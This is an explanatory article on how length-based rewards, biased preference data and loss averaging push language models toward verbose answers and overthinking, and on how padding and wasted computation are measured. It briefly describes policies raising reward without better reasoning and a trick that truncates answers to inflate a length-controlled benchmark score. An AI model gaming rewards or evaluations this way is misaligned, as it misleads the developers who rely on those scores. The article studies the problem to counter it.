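# Length-Based Rewards in Language Model Training and the Verbosity They Cause

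## How training rewards a model, and how length enters the reward

Large language models often write more than their readers need, partly because of how they are trained. Developers score a model's responses and adjust the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. If the score rises with length, even unintentionally, the model learns to write longer responses. A length-based reward in the strict sense includes the number of tokens in its formula, but human raters who like long answers, or the arithmetic of the training algorithm, can also push the model toward length. The time, energy and price of an answer grow roughly in line with its length, because the model runs its whole computation again for every token it writes. *Beyond Truncation* (2026) reports an energy use of about 1.9 joules per token for Mistral-7B, a small open model, on a single graphics card.

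### Policies and rewards

A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word. The model writes one token at a time. Given the prompt and everything written so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token, and a sampler draws one. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and researchers call a model viewed this way a policy. A rollout is one complete response sampled from the policy during training.

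A model might be given the prompt "A train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 17:05. How long does the journey take?" One rollout might contain only "2 hours 25 minutes". Another might count two hours to 16:40, add the remaining 25 minutes, and reach the same answer. A third might wrongly answer 2 hours 35 minutes. Training requires a numerical reward for each rollout.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the training that follows a model's initial training on raw text into three kinds. Instruction fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example responses, without an explicit reward. Preference fine-tuning, which includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses people's judgements of which response is better. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards bases the reward on a check of whether the response is correct.

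For the train question, a program compares the final answer with 2 hours 25 minutes and returns 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. The terse rollout and the worked one both score 1. For code, the program runs tests. Developers like such rewards partly because they are hard to cheat. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) reports that DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of the training of its reasoning model R1-Zero because it feared the policy would find ways to raise its score without reasoning better.

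Most requests have no such check. If the prompt had been "Explain how to read a railway timetable", somebody would have to judge. In the pipeline that Wang and colleagues describe, people rank four to nine responses to each prompt, developers split the rankings into pairs, and a reward model learns to predict the preferred response in each pair. The reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and response $y$. Developers fit it so that the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

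$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A response that scores one point higher than another should be preferred in about 73% of comparisons between them. The score then serves as the reward.

A reward model is only reliable on text resembling what it saw in its own training, so developers usually add a KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from the model it started from. With $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the starting model and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty, training maximises the average of

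$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

A response that has become much more likely than it was at the start has to earn the difference in reward. The best possible policy under this objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

### Two ways of updating the policy

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), typically trains a second model, about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO replaces that model with a comparison among a group of rollouts sampled for the same prompt. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

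Suppose eight rollouts answer the train question and six are right. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely, and a clipping rule limits how much changing any one token's probability can improve the objective. The published GRPO formula averages over the tokens in each rollout and subtracts the KL penalty separately. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question, a maximum length of 1,024 tokens and a β of 0.04.

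DPO, Direct Preference Optimization, does without both the reward model and the sampling loop. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the formula for the best policy above and solved it for the reward. The result is $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and this term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. What remains is a loss on pairs, with $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one:

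$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

In DPO, developers sample two responses to the train question, ask someone which is better, and adjust the policy to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the policy still ranks incorrectly. If the rater chose the worked answer over the terse one because it was easier to follow, DPO has no record of that reason, so it reinforces the answer's length along with its clarity.

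### Length, verbosity, padding and overthinking

The length of a response is the number of tokens in it. Padding is the tokens that could be removed without making the response less correct, complete or clear, and a response is verbose when much of it is padding. A long response isn't necessarily verbose, since even a forty-page proof may contain no padding. But suppose a user asks how long a train journey takes and the model replies, "Great question! I'm happy to help you with your train journey today. It takes 2 hours 25 minutes." Only the last four of those eighteen words answer the question.

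*ConCISE* (2025), which proposes a metric for conciseness, defines it as using the fewest words without sacrificing accuracy. This definition is nearly right, but a proof with half its steps missing can still be accurate, so the definition of padding should also include completeness and clarity. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) avoids most of this difficulty by testing only prompts for which a brief reply is ideal, so that replies can be compared with the shortest sufficient answer.

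A shorter response also does not prove that the longer one contained padding. *Beyond Truncation* reports that three open models shortened their answers by 36 to 50% when told to be concise. The models wrote different, smaller answers instead of deleting restatements from the old ones, and they left out some content that a reader might have wanted.

Overthinking is the corresponding problem in reasoning models, which write out a long working text before they answer. A model overthinks when it continues reasoning after this has stopped improving the answer. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) counts reasoning after the first correct answer as overthinking and distinguishes two kinds. In verbose overthinking, the extra steps waste computation without changing the answer. In harmful overthinking, the model reaches the right answer and then reasons its way to a wrong one. This would have happened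 if the rollout had reached 2 hours 25 minutes, rechecked the subtraction, and ended with 2 hours 35 minutes.

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) finds that, across five models, 41 to 52% of reasoning tokens come after the earliest step at which a model's trial answer matches its final one. That step can be identified only in hindsight, once the final answer is known. Any later check of the answer counts as redundant, even if the same check might have caught an error on another problem. The definition applies whether the final answer is right or wrong.

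Length alone is a poor sign of overthinking. *Know When to Stop* (2026) found that accuracy fell steadily as responses grew longer in 960 reasoning traces from Nemotron-4B on competition mathematics, and took this to confirm that the extra computation was largely unproductive. But hard problems would produce much the same pattern, because they require more reasoning and also cause more mistakes. The paper's proposal is more careful. It would discourage reflection that leads to wrong answers and keep reflection that corrects errors.

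### Four routes from length to reward

The open route is a reward stated in tokens. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, built one as an experiment, to see how much of RLHF's apparent benefit length alone could reproduce. Their reward was

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|,$$

where $L$ is a target length, 156 tokens for one set of long-form questions. The content of the response does not enter the formula at all. A token term can equally well push the other way: Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, subtracted a fixed number of points per 100 tokens from a reward model's score.

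Length can also enter the reward unintentionally, when a reward model learns to prefer long answers. If raters tend to choose the fuller of two explanations, a reward model can predict their choices fairly well from length. Singhal and colleagues found strong correlations between length and score, though they note that length may be legitimate to reward where it carries more information. A reward model that has learned the correlation will reward extra tokens whether or not they add information.

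A loss can treat long and short responses unequally even when the rewards are fair, which makes the bias harder to notice. The algorithm combines per-token terms into one number, and how it averages them determines how much each token counts. Lambert gives an example of two responses, of four and seven tokens, that have the same advantage. If the loss averages within each response first, each token of the shorter one gets a gradient of 0.25 and each token of the longer one gets 0.14. Dividing by the total number of tokens, or by a fixed maximum length, gives all tokens equal weight but gives the longer response more influence overall. GRPO's original formula averages within each response, and *OR Else* (2026) notes that a variant called Dr. GRPO corrects a resulting bias that can favour longer responses. DPO's loss sums over tokens without dividing, so a long response contributes more terms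 to the total.

On the remaining route, extra reasoning can raise the chance of a correct answer, so a verifiable reward indirectly favours it. If four of the eight rollouts in the earlier example wrote out the steps and were all right, while the other four answered at once and only two were right, the average advantage would be +0.58 for the worked rollouts and −0.58 for the immediate ones. Training would then push the policy towards writing out the steps, even though the reward contains no length term and no rater has shown a preference for long answers. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that more reasoning generally helps but that too much can lower performance, and that wrong answers often come with longer chains than right ones.

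### Why a small bonus per token matters

A bonus of 0.001 per token looks negligible beside a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Whether it is depends on β. Take two equally good answers to the train question, one of them 100 tokens longer. Its extra reward is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. Under the formula for the best policy, the odds of the longer answer against the shorter one change by a factor of

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{0.1}{0.05}\right) = \exp(2) \approx 7.4$$

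when β is 0.05. If the starting model chose between just these two and gave the longer one 10% of the time, the best policy would give it about 45% of the time. The same factor applies to whole classes of equally good responses that differ by 100 tokens.

Each extra token multiplies a response's weight by exp(0.02), or about 1.02, so an answer 300 tokens longer has its weight multiplied by about 400. If a starting model has a 1% chance of stopping after every token, its responses average 100 tokens. Each further token then lowers the weight by 1%, because the starting model might have stopped, and raises it by 2%, because of the reward. The weight therefore keeps growing with length, and only a hard cap ends the growth. This example exaggerates the problem, since real models stop when they have finished an answer, but it shows that the KL penalty does not guarantee a sensible length.

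Correctness still dominates when one answer is right and another is wrong, since the wrong answer would need 1,000 extra tokens to earn the same reward. When answers are equally correct, only the length bonus separates their rewards, so the longer answer scores higher.

Whether a bonus is small also depends on β and the scale of the rewards. Lamparth and colleagues explain that multiplying all rewards by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by it. They used a β of 0.02, at which the 100-token difference would produce a factor of about 150. Wang and colleagues list some recent recipes that have no KL penalty, including those for OLMo 3, a fully open model, and Magistral, from the French company Mistral AI. Without the penalty, the objective has no term that discourages drift towards longer responses.

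GRPO complicates this by rescaling rewards within each group. Suppose all eight rollouts are correct, four of them 20 tokens long and four 60, with the bonus of 0.001 per token. The rewards are 1.02 and 1.06, with a standard deviation of 0.02, so the advantages are −1 for the short answers and +1 for the long ones. A bonus a hundred times larger would give the same advantages. Once a policy gets most of its prompts right, even a tiny length bonus can therefore determine the update on those prompts.

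The exponential formula describes where training would end if it ran to the optimum, but actual runs can stop well short of it. In the length-only experiment by Singhal and colleagues, β was 0.04 and the target was 156 tokens, so the formula would favour a response at the target over one 50 tokens shorter by about 3,000 to 1. Average length on that dataset rose only from 100 tokens to 118, though it reached 167 with the KL penalty switched off. The formula is therefore a good guide to the direction of the pressure on length, but it doesn't reliably predict the length a particular run will produce.

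### The text on which rewards act

A reward can only affect training through the responses the model samples, and these depend partly on the sampling temperature, a number that flattens or sharpens the distribution from which each next token is drawn. At a very low temperature, the eight rollouts may be nearly identical, in which case they get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. At a higher temperature, the rollouts vary more in both length and correctness. A reward that favours brevity can't reinforce short correct rollouts if the model never samples any.

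In a handoff, one agent or model call passes work to the next through a written message, summary or draft. Developers train on a good deal of text produced this way, since synthetic data, as Lambert defines it, includes existing content that a model has rewritten. One model might solve the train question, a second might turn the solution into a friendly explanation, and a third might condense it. If the second adds a greeting and the third leaves it in, the greeting goes into the training examples before any reward is computed.

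## How to measure padding and wasted computation

Average length is the easiest figure to collect, but it can't show waste by itself. Suppose a reasoning model spends 2,000 tokens on each problem it gets right and 8,000 on each one it gets wrong. If it solves half of a test set, it averages 5,000 tokens. If further training lets it solve 80%, the average drops to 3,200, even though right and wrong answers are each as long as before.

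The average token count can also drop because the model has got worse, which token counts alone don't show. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, trained a small reasoning model under a length limit, using only problems that it solved at most half the time. Its responses became much shorter early in training, and its scores on several mathematics benchmarks fell.

An evaluator therefore has to compare length with what the response achieved. The method depends on whether a program can check the answer.

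### Open-ended answers: comparing quality at equal length

A common measure for open-ended requests is the win rate, which is roughly how often a judge prefers the tested model's answer to a fixed baseline model's answer. The AlpacaEval benchmark gives both models the same 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the baseline answers and also judged each comparison, giving a probability that the tested model's answer was better.

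*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how strongly this judge favours length by changing only the prompt. The baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was told to be as concise as possible and 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible.

Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences, with $m$ for the tested model, $b$ for the baseline and $x$ for the instruction:

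$$P(m \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\text{len}_m - \text{len}_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right).$$

The first difference, $\theta_m - \theta_b$, is the model's overall strength relative to the baseline. In the length term, $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences, and tanh flattens out, so an enormous difference counts for little more than a large one. The coefficient $\phi$ is fitted separately for each model. The last term accounts for the instruction's difficulty, $\gamma_x$, which makes the estimate more precise. Dubois and colleagues then set the length term to zero and average the resulting predictions over all instructions.

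Suppose the strength term is −0.4, $\phi$ is 1 and the difficulty term is zero. If the tested answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is tanh(1), or about 0.76, and the predicted chance of winning is σ(0.36), about 59%. Removing the length term lowers that chance to σ(−0.4), about 40%, so the model would lose most such comparisons instead of winning most of them.

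In practice the correction removes much of the effect of prompting for length, though not all of it:

| Model | Win rate: concise / standard / detailed prompt | Length-controlled: concise / standard / detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 22.9 / 50.0 / 64.3 | 41.9 / 50.0 / 51.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 / 15.7 / 24.4 | 18.2 / 25.3 / 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 / 18.3 / 24.6 | 23.0 / 23.7 / 23.2 |

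The corrected ranking also agrees better with Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from anonymous models. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The evidence for that improvement is suggestive (p = 0.07). Arena voters may also favour long answers, so close agreement with them doesn't prove that the correction removed the length effect.

The regression controls for length but has no information about content. Suppose a model writes longer answers only to medical questions, where it adds the drug interactions a patient needs to know about. The judge prefers those answers for their content. Because the wins correlate with length, the correction removes credit the model deserved. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes an evaluator wants to compare the models as if their answers had the same length, but that assumption is wrong for the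 medical questions.

The error can also go the other way. If a model's answers are longer than the baseline's by the same large margin on every instruction, the length term hardly varies, and the regression can't separate the effect of length from the strength of the model. A mild penalty on large values of $\phi$ then tends to make the regression attribute the model's results to its strength. Dubois and colleagues added this penalty to block a trick in which a developer cuts a model's weak answers to a few characters so that the regression attributes their losses to length. The trick raised a doctored GPT-4's score from 3.7% to 25.9% without the penalty and to 12.2% with it.

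*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that a single model's length-controlled win rate still varied between 23% and 29% depending on the length requested. The paper argues that many requests have no well-defined expected length, and that evaluators should put a length limit in the prompt. Setting a limit is the better test when the user has a length in mind. Neither method measures padding, which requires someone to delete passages from an answer and judge what it has lost.

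### Checkable tasks: length, budgets and cost per solution

When a program can check the answers, the evaluator can start by reporting length separately for right and wrong responses. The model whose accuracy rose from 50% to 80% would average 2,000 tokens on right responses and 8,000 on wrong ones both before and after training, so the evaluator would not mistake its lower overall average for shorter reasoning.

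The same split can explain a rise in length. In one run, Wu and colleagues excluded every rollout above the target length from the training update. After about 200 steps, the model began to produce overlong outputs, and almost all of them were wrong. Average length alone would have shown the increase but not how few of the overlong outputs were correct.

The next measurement is accuracy at several token budgets. The evaluator caps responses at 2,000 tokens, then 4,000 and so on, and plots the share of problems solved under each cap. Wu and colleagues recommend budgets from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens because the ranking of training methods can reverse between them. In their experiments, an aggressive length penalty taken from the Kimi 1.5 model did best at 2,000 tokens, where many responses from other models were still unfinished, but its accuracy stagnated or collapsed at 32,000.

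Some researchers reduce the curve to a single number, the area beneath it. *Correct, Concise and Complete*, a paper from Amazon, plots an accuracy score adjusted for overthinking against thresholds of up to 2,000 tokens for Qwen3-8B. The area is a convenient summary, but it depends on the range of budgets, and two curves that cross can have the same area. The curve itself is more useful to anyone who knows which budget they will use.

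Average accuracy at each budget can also hide changes in how many problems a model solves at least once. Wu and colleagues report both the average accuracy over eight attempts and the share of problems solved at least once in eight. After they shortened the responses of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 6,900 tokens to 5,100 on AIME 2025, a 30-problem mathematics exam, average accuracy stayed at 60.83%, but the share solved at least once fell from 83.33% to 76.67%. That difference is only two problems and could be chance.

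Tokens per solved problem combines accuracy and length in one figure:

$$\text{tokens per solved problem} = \frac{\text{tokens spent on all problems}}{\text{number of problems solved}}.$$

The number of tokens used per solved problem should include tokens from failed attempts, because those cost money too. Suppose model A solves 80 of 100 problems, using 2,000 tokens per attempt, and model B solves 84, using 6,000 per attempt. A uses 200,000 tokens in total, or 2,500 per solved problem, while B uses 600,000, or about 7,143 per solved problem.

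Those averages still understate how many tokens B uses to gain its advantage. B uses 400,000 more tokens than A and solves four more problems, so each additional solution takes 100,000 tokens. That may be well worth it for fixing bugs in a bank's payment system, but it is far too much for homework exercises.

A may also be able to match B with fewer tokens. If the check is available when the model is in use, A can retry its 20 failures for another 40,000 tokens. If it solves four of them, it will have solved as many problems as B with 240,000 tokens in total, or about 2,857 per solved problem.

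Accuracy has to appear beside the ratio, because a model can have a low ratio and still solve few problems. A third model that answered every problem in 100 tokens and solved only 20 would use 500 tokens per solved problem, one-fifth of A's figure.

### Locating the first correct step

None of these measurements shows where in a response the waste lies. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, a study from Beihang University and ByteDance, looked for the point at which a model first writes down the correct answer. They split each response into steps at line breaks and calculated

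$$\text{ratio of the first correct step} = \frac{\text{position of the first step with the correct answer}}{\text{total number of steps}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the answer first appears in the last step. In one response, the model reached the correct answer after 500 tokens and then wrote 452 more, so 47% of the response came after the answer.

Huang and colleagues calculated the ratio for three models' correct responses on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and found superfluous steps in more than half of those responses. The project page for *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* reports a higher share, with over 80% of the ratios below 1. The average ratio was about 0.6, which means that about 40% of the steps came after the first correct one. Neither further training nor a stronger model improved the ratio much.

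These ratios are shares of steps, which can differ from shares of tokens. If a model writes three long paragraphs of derivation followed by seven one-line checks, its ratio is 0.3 even though most of its tokens came before the answer. *Step-Tagging* (2025) also notes that researchers define a reasoning step in many ways. In addition, an intermediate result can equal the final answer by coincidence, so the number appears early.

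*The Termination Circuit*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes forcing a model to answer at successive points in its reasoning and finding the earliest point from which the forced answer is correct and remains so. The median point was about 30% of the way through the reasoning. This method is stricter in requiring the answer to stay correct, but it can also count an answer before the model has written it down. Its figure is not directly comparable with ByteDance's 0.6, or with the 41 to 52% of tokens that *Stop When Reasoning Converges* counted after the first match with the final answer.

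### What SAGE changed

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the same models could reach correct answers in fewer tokens. They built a search that follows several lines of reasoning at once and keeps those with the highest average log-probability per token. On 100 problems from MATH-500, a 7-billion-parameter model using this search got 92% right with an average response of 2,609 tokens, compared with 84% and 3,419 tokens with ordinary sampling. When the marker that ends the reasoning became a candidate in one of these lines, it usually ranked first. They conclude from this that reasoning models implicitly know when to stop.

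The search didn't retrain the model, so it shows that the model could already produce shorter correct responses. It doesn't show that the search reduced computation, because it followed four candidates to return one. The length of the final response doesn't include the tokens generated for the discarded candidates.

SAGE, short for Self-Aware Guided Efficient Reasoning, is a version that uses less compute and extends each candidate by a whole step at a time. SAGE-RL uses it during training, so that the finished model can answer with ordinary sampling. For each problem, two of the eight rollouts come from SAGE and six from normal sampling, while the reward and the update rule stay the same. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model took 30.2 hours with SAGE-RL, compared with 27.1 hours with plain GRPO.

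The table gives results for that model (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B) and for Qwen3-8B. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that applies its clipping rule to whole responses. The last column is length divided by accuracy.

| Model and test | Training | Accuracy | Average tokens | Tokens per solved problem (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B, MATH-500 | None added | 83.2% | 4,882 | 5,870 |
| | GRPO | 83.6% | 3,907 | 4,670 |
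| | SAGE with GRPO | 84.8% | 2,915 | 3,440 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | None added | 67.3% | 18,342 | 27,250 |
| | GSPO | 66.2% | 14,082 | 21,270 |
| | SAGE with GSPO | 66.0% | 9,183 | 13,910 |

About half of the reduction on MATH-500 also occurred with plain GRPO, so only the rest can be attributed to SAGE. Training capped rollouts at about 8,200 tokens, which may explain some of the reduction with GRPO, since a rollout that reaches the cap before giving an answer receives no reward.

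The Decoder's *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution* reports that Qwen3-8B's responses were cut in half without reducing accuracy. In the paper's results, accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points. That is less than half a problem on a 30-problem exam, and plain GSPO lost almost as much, so there is little reason to attribute the drop to SAGE.

The first-correct-step ratio also rose after SAGE-RL, meaning the models more often stopped as soon as they had the answer. But a rising ratio isn't sufficient evidence of better reasoning, because it covers only correct responses. A model that always stopped at its first answer, right or wrong, would score close to 1.

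### Is checking after a correct step always waste?

A check that is redundant on one problem may catch an error on another, so it is more useful to compare checking with not checking across the whole set of problems.

Suppose a model's first answer is right on 80 of 100 problems, and it then spends 450 tokens checking each one. The checks correct five wrong answers and make one right answer wrong, which leaves 84 correct. They use 45,000 tokens for a net gain of four solutions, or 11,250 tokens each, far fewer than the 100,000 that model B needed. Yet 79 of the checks would still count as superfluous under the first-correct-step ratio.

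An evaluator can measure the effect of checking by scoring each response at its first complete answer and again at its end, including responses whose first answer was wrong. The evaluator can then compare the gain in accuracy with the number of extra tokens used. Easy and hard problems are worth measuring separately, since the best length of reasoning varies with difficulty.

The SAGE results suggest that many checks did little for accuracy on these mathematics tests, because accuracy mostly held up as responses shortened. However, when Wu and colleagues trained a model only on hard problems, it began to omit double-checking as its reasoning collapsed. The model lost much else as well, so this case doesn't show how much the checking mattered. Their more successful training removed fillers such as "Hmm", restatements of the problem and laboured arithmetic, which are much closer to padding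 than checks are.

### Agents: the cost of the whole task

An agent repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. Each call to the model usually includes the conversation so far, so if an omission in one message leads to extra calls, they can require more computation than the omitted text would have.

Suppose an agent has 30,000 tokens of context and ten turns left when a test command returns 2,000 tokens of output. If the context otherwise stays the same size, the ten turns process 320,000 input tokens. Cutting the output to 500 tokens reduces that to 305,000. But if the cut removes the line that names the failing test, the agent needs an extra turn of 30,500 tokens to ask for the full output and then carries both versions through the ten remaining turns, which brings the total to 355,500.

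The shorter message saves 15,000 tokens when the agent can do without the missing text and adds 35,500 when it can't. It reduces average token use only if the agent needs the text less than about 30% of the time. Discounts for repeated context would change these amounts, but the evaluator would still have to count the extra call.

GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* describes this happening in Copilot, the company's coding assistant. GitHub tested a utility called RTK, which shortens the output of shell commands before an agent reads it. Agents sometimes reopened the original output or ran the command again to recover what was missing. With RTK, tasks used more tokens and took longer on average, while the completion rate held steady. GitHub limits this finding to its own set-up and workloads.

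GitHub then built a more selective compressor that shortens repetitive text, such as installation logs, but leaves source code and the output of arbitrary scripts unchanged. The company also measured how often agents opened the saved original or repeated a command. This recovery rate is useful for testing any attempt to shorten messages, because it can reveal missing information even when the agent eventually completes the task.

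Some savings came from removing text or calls that the agents didn't need. Copilot's file reader had numbered every line, though its current editing tools no longer used the numbers. Removing them cut the average daily model cost per user by about 3%. Another change delivered the results of background jobs with the notice that they had finished, so two jobs needed one model call instead of four.

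GitHub reports savings of 2.3 to 5.5% from four such changes, tested in separate experiments with users, and says it found no material loss of quality. It warns that the savings may not be additive. Because GitHub is reporting on its own product and gives no sample sizes or margins of error, its figures are better evidence that the problem occurs than of how much another developer would save.

Results may not transfer between products, even within one company. GitHub found that a tighter set of instructions for its file tools worked well in code review but raised costs in its command-line agent. For an agent, the equivalent of tokens per solved problem is total cost per completed task, including every model call, retry and failed task. This has to be measured in the product where the change will run.

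## How human preferences and reward models come to favour long answers

Training on preferences can turn a slight liking for longer answers into a large increase in length. People choose the longer of two answers a little more than half the time. A reward model fitted to those choices learns to score longer answers higher, and reinforcement learning then rewards length in everything the policy writes, including answers much longer than the ones people compared.

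### A slight preference in the comparisons

Singhal and colleagues followed this process in three datasets of comparisons. In WebGPT, people judged answers to open-ended questions. Stack consists of pairs of answers from the technical site Stack Exchange, with the more upvoted answer labelled as preferred. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers in each pair, and it wrote the one labelled worse under an added instruction, such as to be unhelpful.

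Always picking the longer answer would match the labels on 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. RLCD has the highest figure and no human labelled it, so switching to synthetic comparisons doesn't avoid the bias towards length.

The differences in length are small too. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) examined two other collections and found that preferred answers were on average about 5% longer than rejected ones in HH, Anthropic's set of conversations with an AI assistant, and about 8% longer in TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts. Lengths varied far more than that within both the preferred and the rejected answers, and in HH the standard deviation was nearly as large as the mean.

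### How a weak cue becomes a strong one

The reward models that Singhal and colleagues trained followed length much more closely than the labels did. Among eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score averaged 0.72 in WebGPT, 0.55 in Stack and 0.67 in RLCD.

A reward model's scores can have a 0.72 correlation with length even when people prefer the longer answer in only 55.7% of pairs, because the correlation measures only how consistently the score rises with length. If length is the easiest pattern to learn, a reward model can reduce its average error by raising the score slightly for each extra token. Its scores will then follow length closely, even though the longer answer is often not the preferred one. In WebGPT, the reward model agreed with the labels on 61.5% of test pairs, only about six percentage points more than always picking the longer answer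 would.

To find out why reward models rely on length, Singhal and colleagues tracked how far the preferred answer's score exceeded the rejected one's for each training pair over several passes through the data. On most pairs the difference stayed near zero, so the model had learned very little from them. Its confident predictions mostly favoured the longer answer, including the wrong ones. A fairly small set of easy pairs in which the longer answer was preferred may therefore have shaped much of the reward model.

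Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, found the same pattern in a reward model trained on HH. They used it to score 4,000 responses from a model not yet trained with reinforcement learning, and longer responses tended to get higher scores. They describe length as a confounder, a property related both to the features people care about and to the labels. Length also predicts the labels in held-out comparisons, so a reward model that relies on it can look accurate there. This makes ordinary accuracy tests a poor way to find length bias. The reliance on length becomes harmful once reinforcement learning produces responses unlike those in the comparisons.

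Optimisation then magnifies whatever the reward model has learned. Let $P$ be the reward model's predicted probability that people prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$. Combining the formula for $P$ with the one for the best policy shows that training multiplies the odds of $y_1$ against $y_2$ by

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right) = \left(\frac{P}{1-P}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose a reward model has learned only that people prefer the longer of two answers 55.7% of the time, which is odds of about 1.26 to 1. At the β of 0.04 that Singhal and colleagues used, the exponent 1/β is 25. Since 1.26 to the power of 25 is about 300, this slight preference would make the longer answer about 300 times more likely, relative to the shorter one, than it was in the starting model.

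As with the length-only reward, actual training stopped well short of that optimum. But responses still became much longer:

| Collection | Average tokens in the comparisons | Average tokens before PPO | Average tokens after PPO | Share of reward gain at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 169 | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 236 | 203 | 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 45 | 59 | 94 | 27% |

In all three settings, the trained model's responses were longer on average than those in the comparison data. The starting model for Stack already wrote close to the length limit, so its responses had less room to get longer.

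For the last column, Singhal and colleagues sorted responses by length into bands of 20 tokens and measured how much the reward rose within each band. In WebGPT, almost none of the improvement remained. The estimate is rough because responses before and after training overlapped little in length for WebGPT and Stack. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the strength of the KL penalty to keep the lengths closer together, the share of the improvement that remained was 15% for WebGPT, 57% for Stack and 19% for RLCD. Longer responses still accounted for most of the gain in WebGPT and RLCD.

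### What a reward for length alone achieved

If reinforcement learning mostly lengthens responses, a reward based only on length should produce similar results. Singhal and colleagues tested this with the length-only reward described earlier, setting targets of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD.

A panel of twelve simulated annotators, built on OpenAI's models, compared each trained model's answers with those of its starting model on 500 prompts per setting. The model trained with the usual reward model won 58% of comparisons in WebGPT, 58% in Stack and 63% in RLCD. With the length-only reward, the figures were 56%, 59% and 64%. With 500 prompts, differences of one or two points could easily be chance. In these experiments, a reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons therefore had no clear advantage over a formula based only on answer length.

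The policies were 7-billion-parameter Llama models from early 2023. The finding shows that the methods of the time could badly mislead a developer, who would have seen both the reward and the win rate go up and concluded that the answers contained more of what people wanted. Current training pipelines use larger reward models and differently selected data, so the finding doesn't establish how much length contributes to their results.

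### Countermeasures that Singhal and colleagues tried

Four of their countermeasures changed the reinforcement learning: strengthening the KL penalty, subtracting reward for length, dropping responses above a length limit, and rescaling rewards using a running average and standard deviation. In every run where training worked at all, responses still ended up longer than the starting model's. The length penalty stopped the reward from improving on WebGPT and Stack. Dropping long responses did the same on Stack and RLCD.

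Rescaling had its best result in WebGPT, and this was the best single result overall. It reduced the average response from 230 tokens to 128, and the simulated annotators preferred its responses to those of standard PPO 49% of the time. In RLCD, they preferred them only 41% of the time. The stronger KL penalty lost to standard PPO in all three settings and didn't shorten the responses in RLCD.

Changing the comparison data had a larger but unreliable effect. Singhal and colleagues balanced each collection by removing pairs until the longer answer won as often as it lost at each difference in length. In Stack, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.55 to −0.09. The resulting policy averaged 148 tokens, fewer than the starting model, and won 57% of comparisons with standard PPO. In WebGPT, the balanced reward model was barely better than guessing and the reinforcement learning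 failed. In RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

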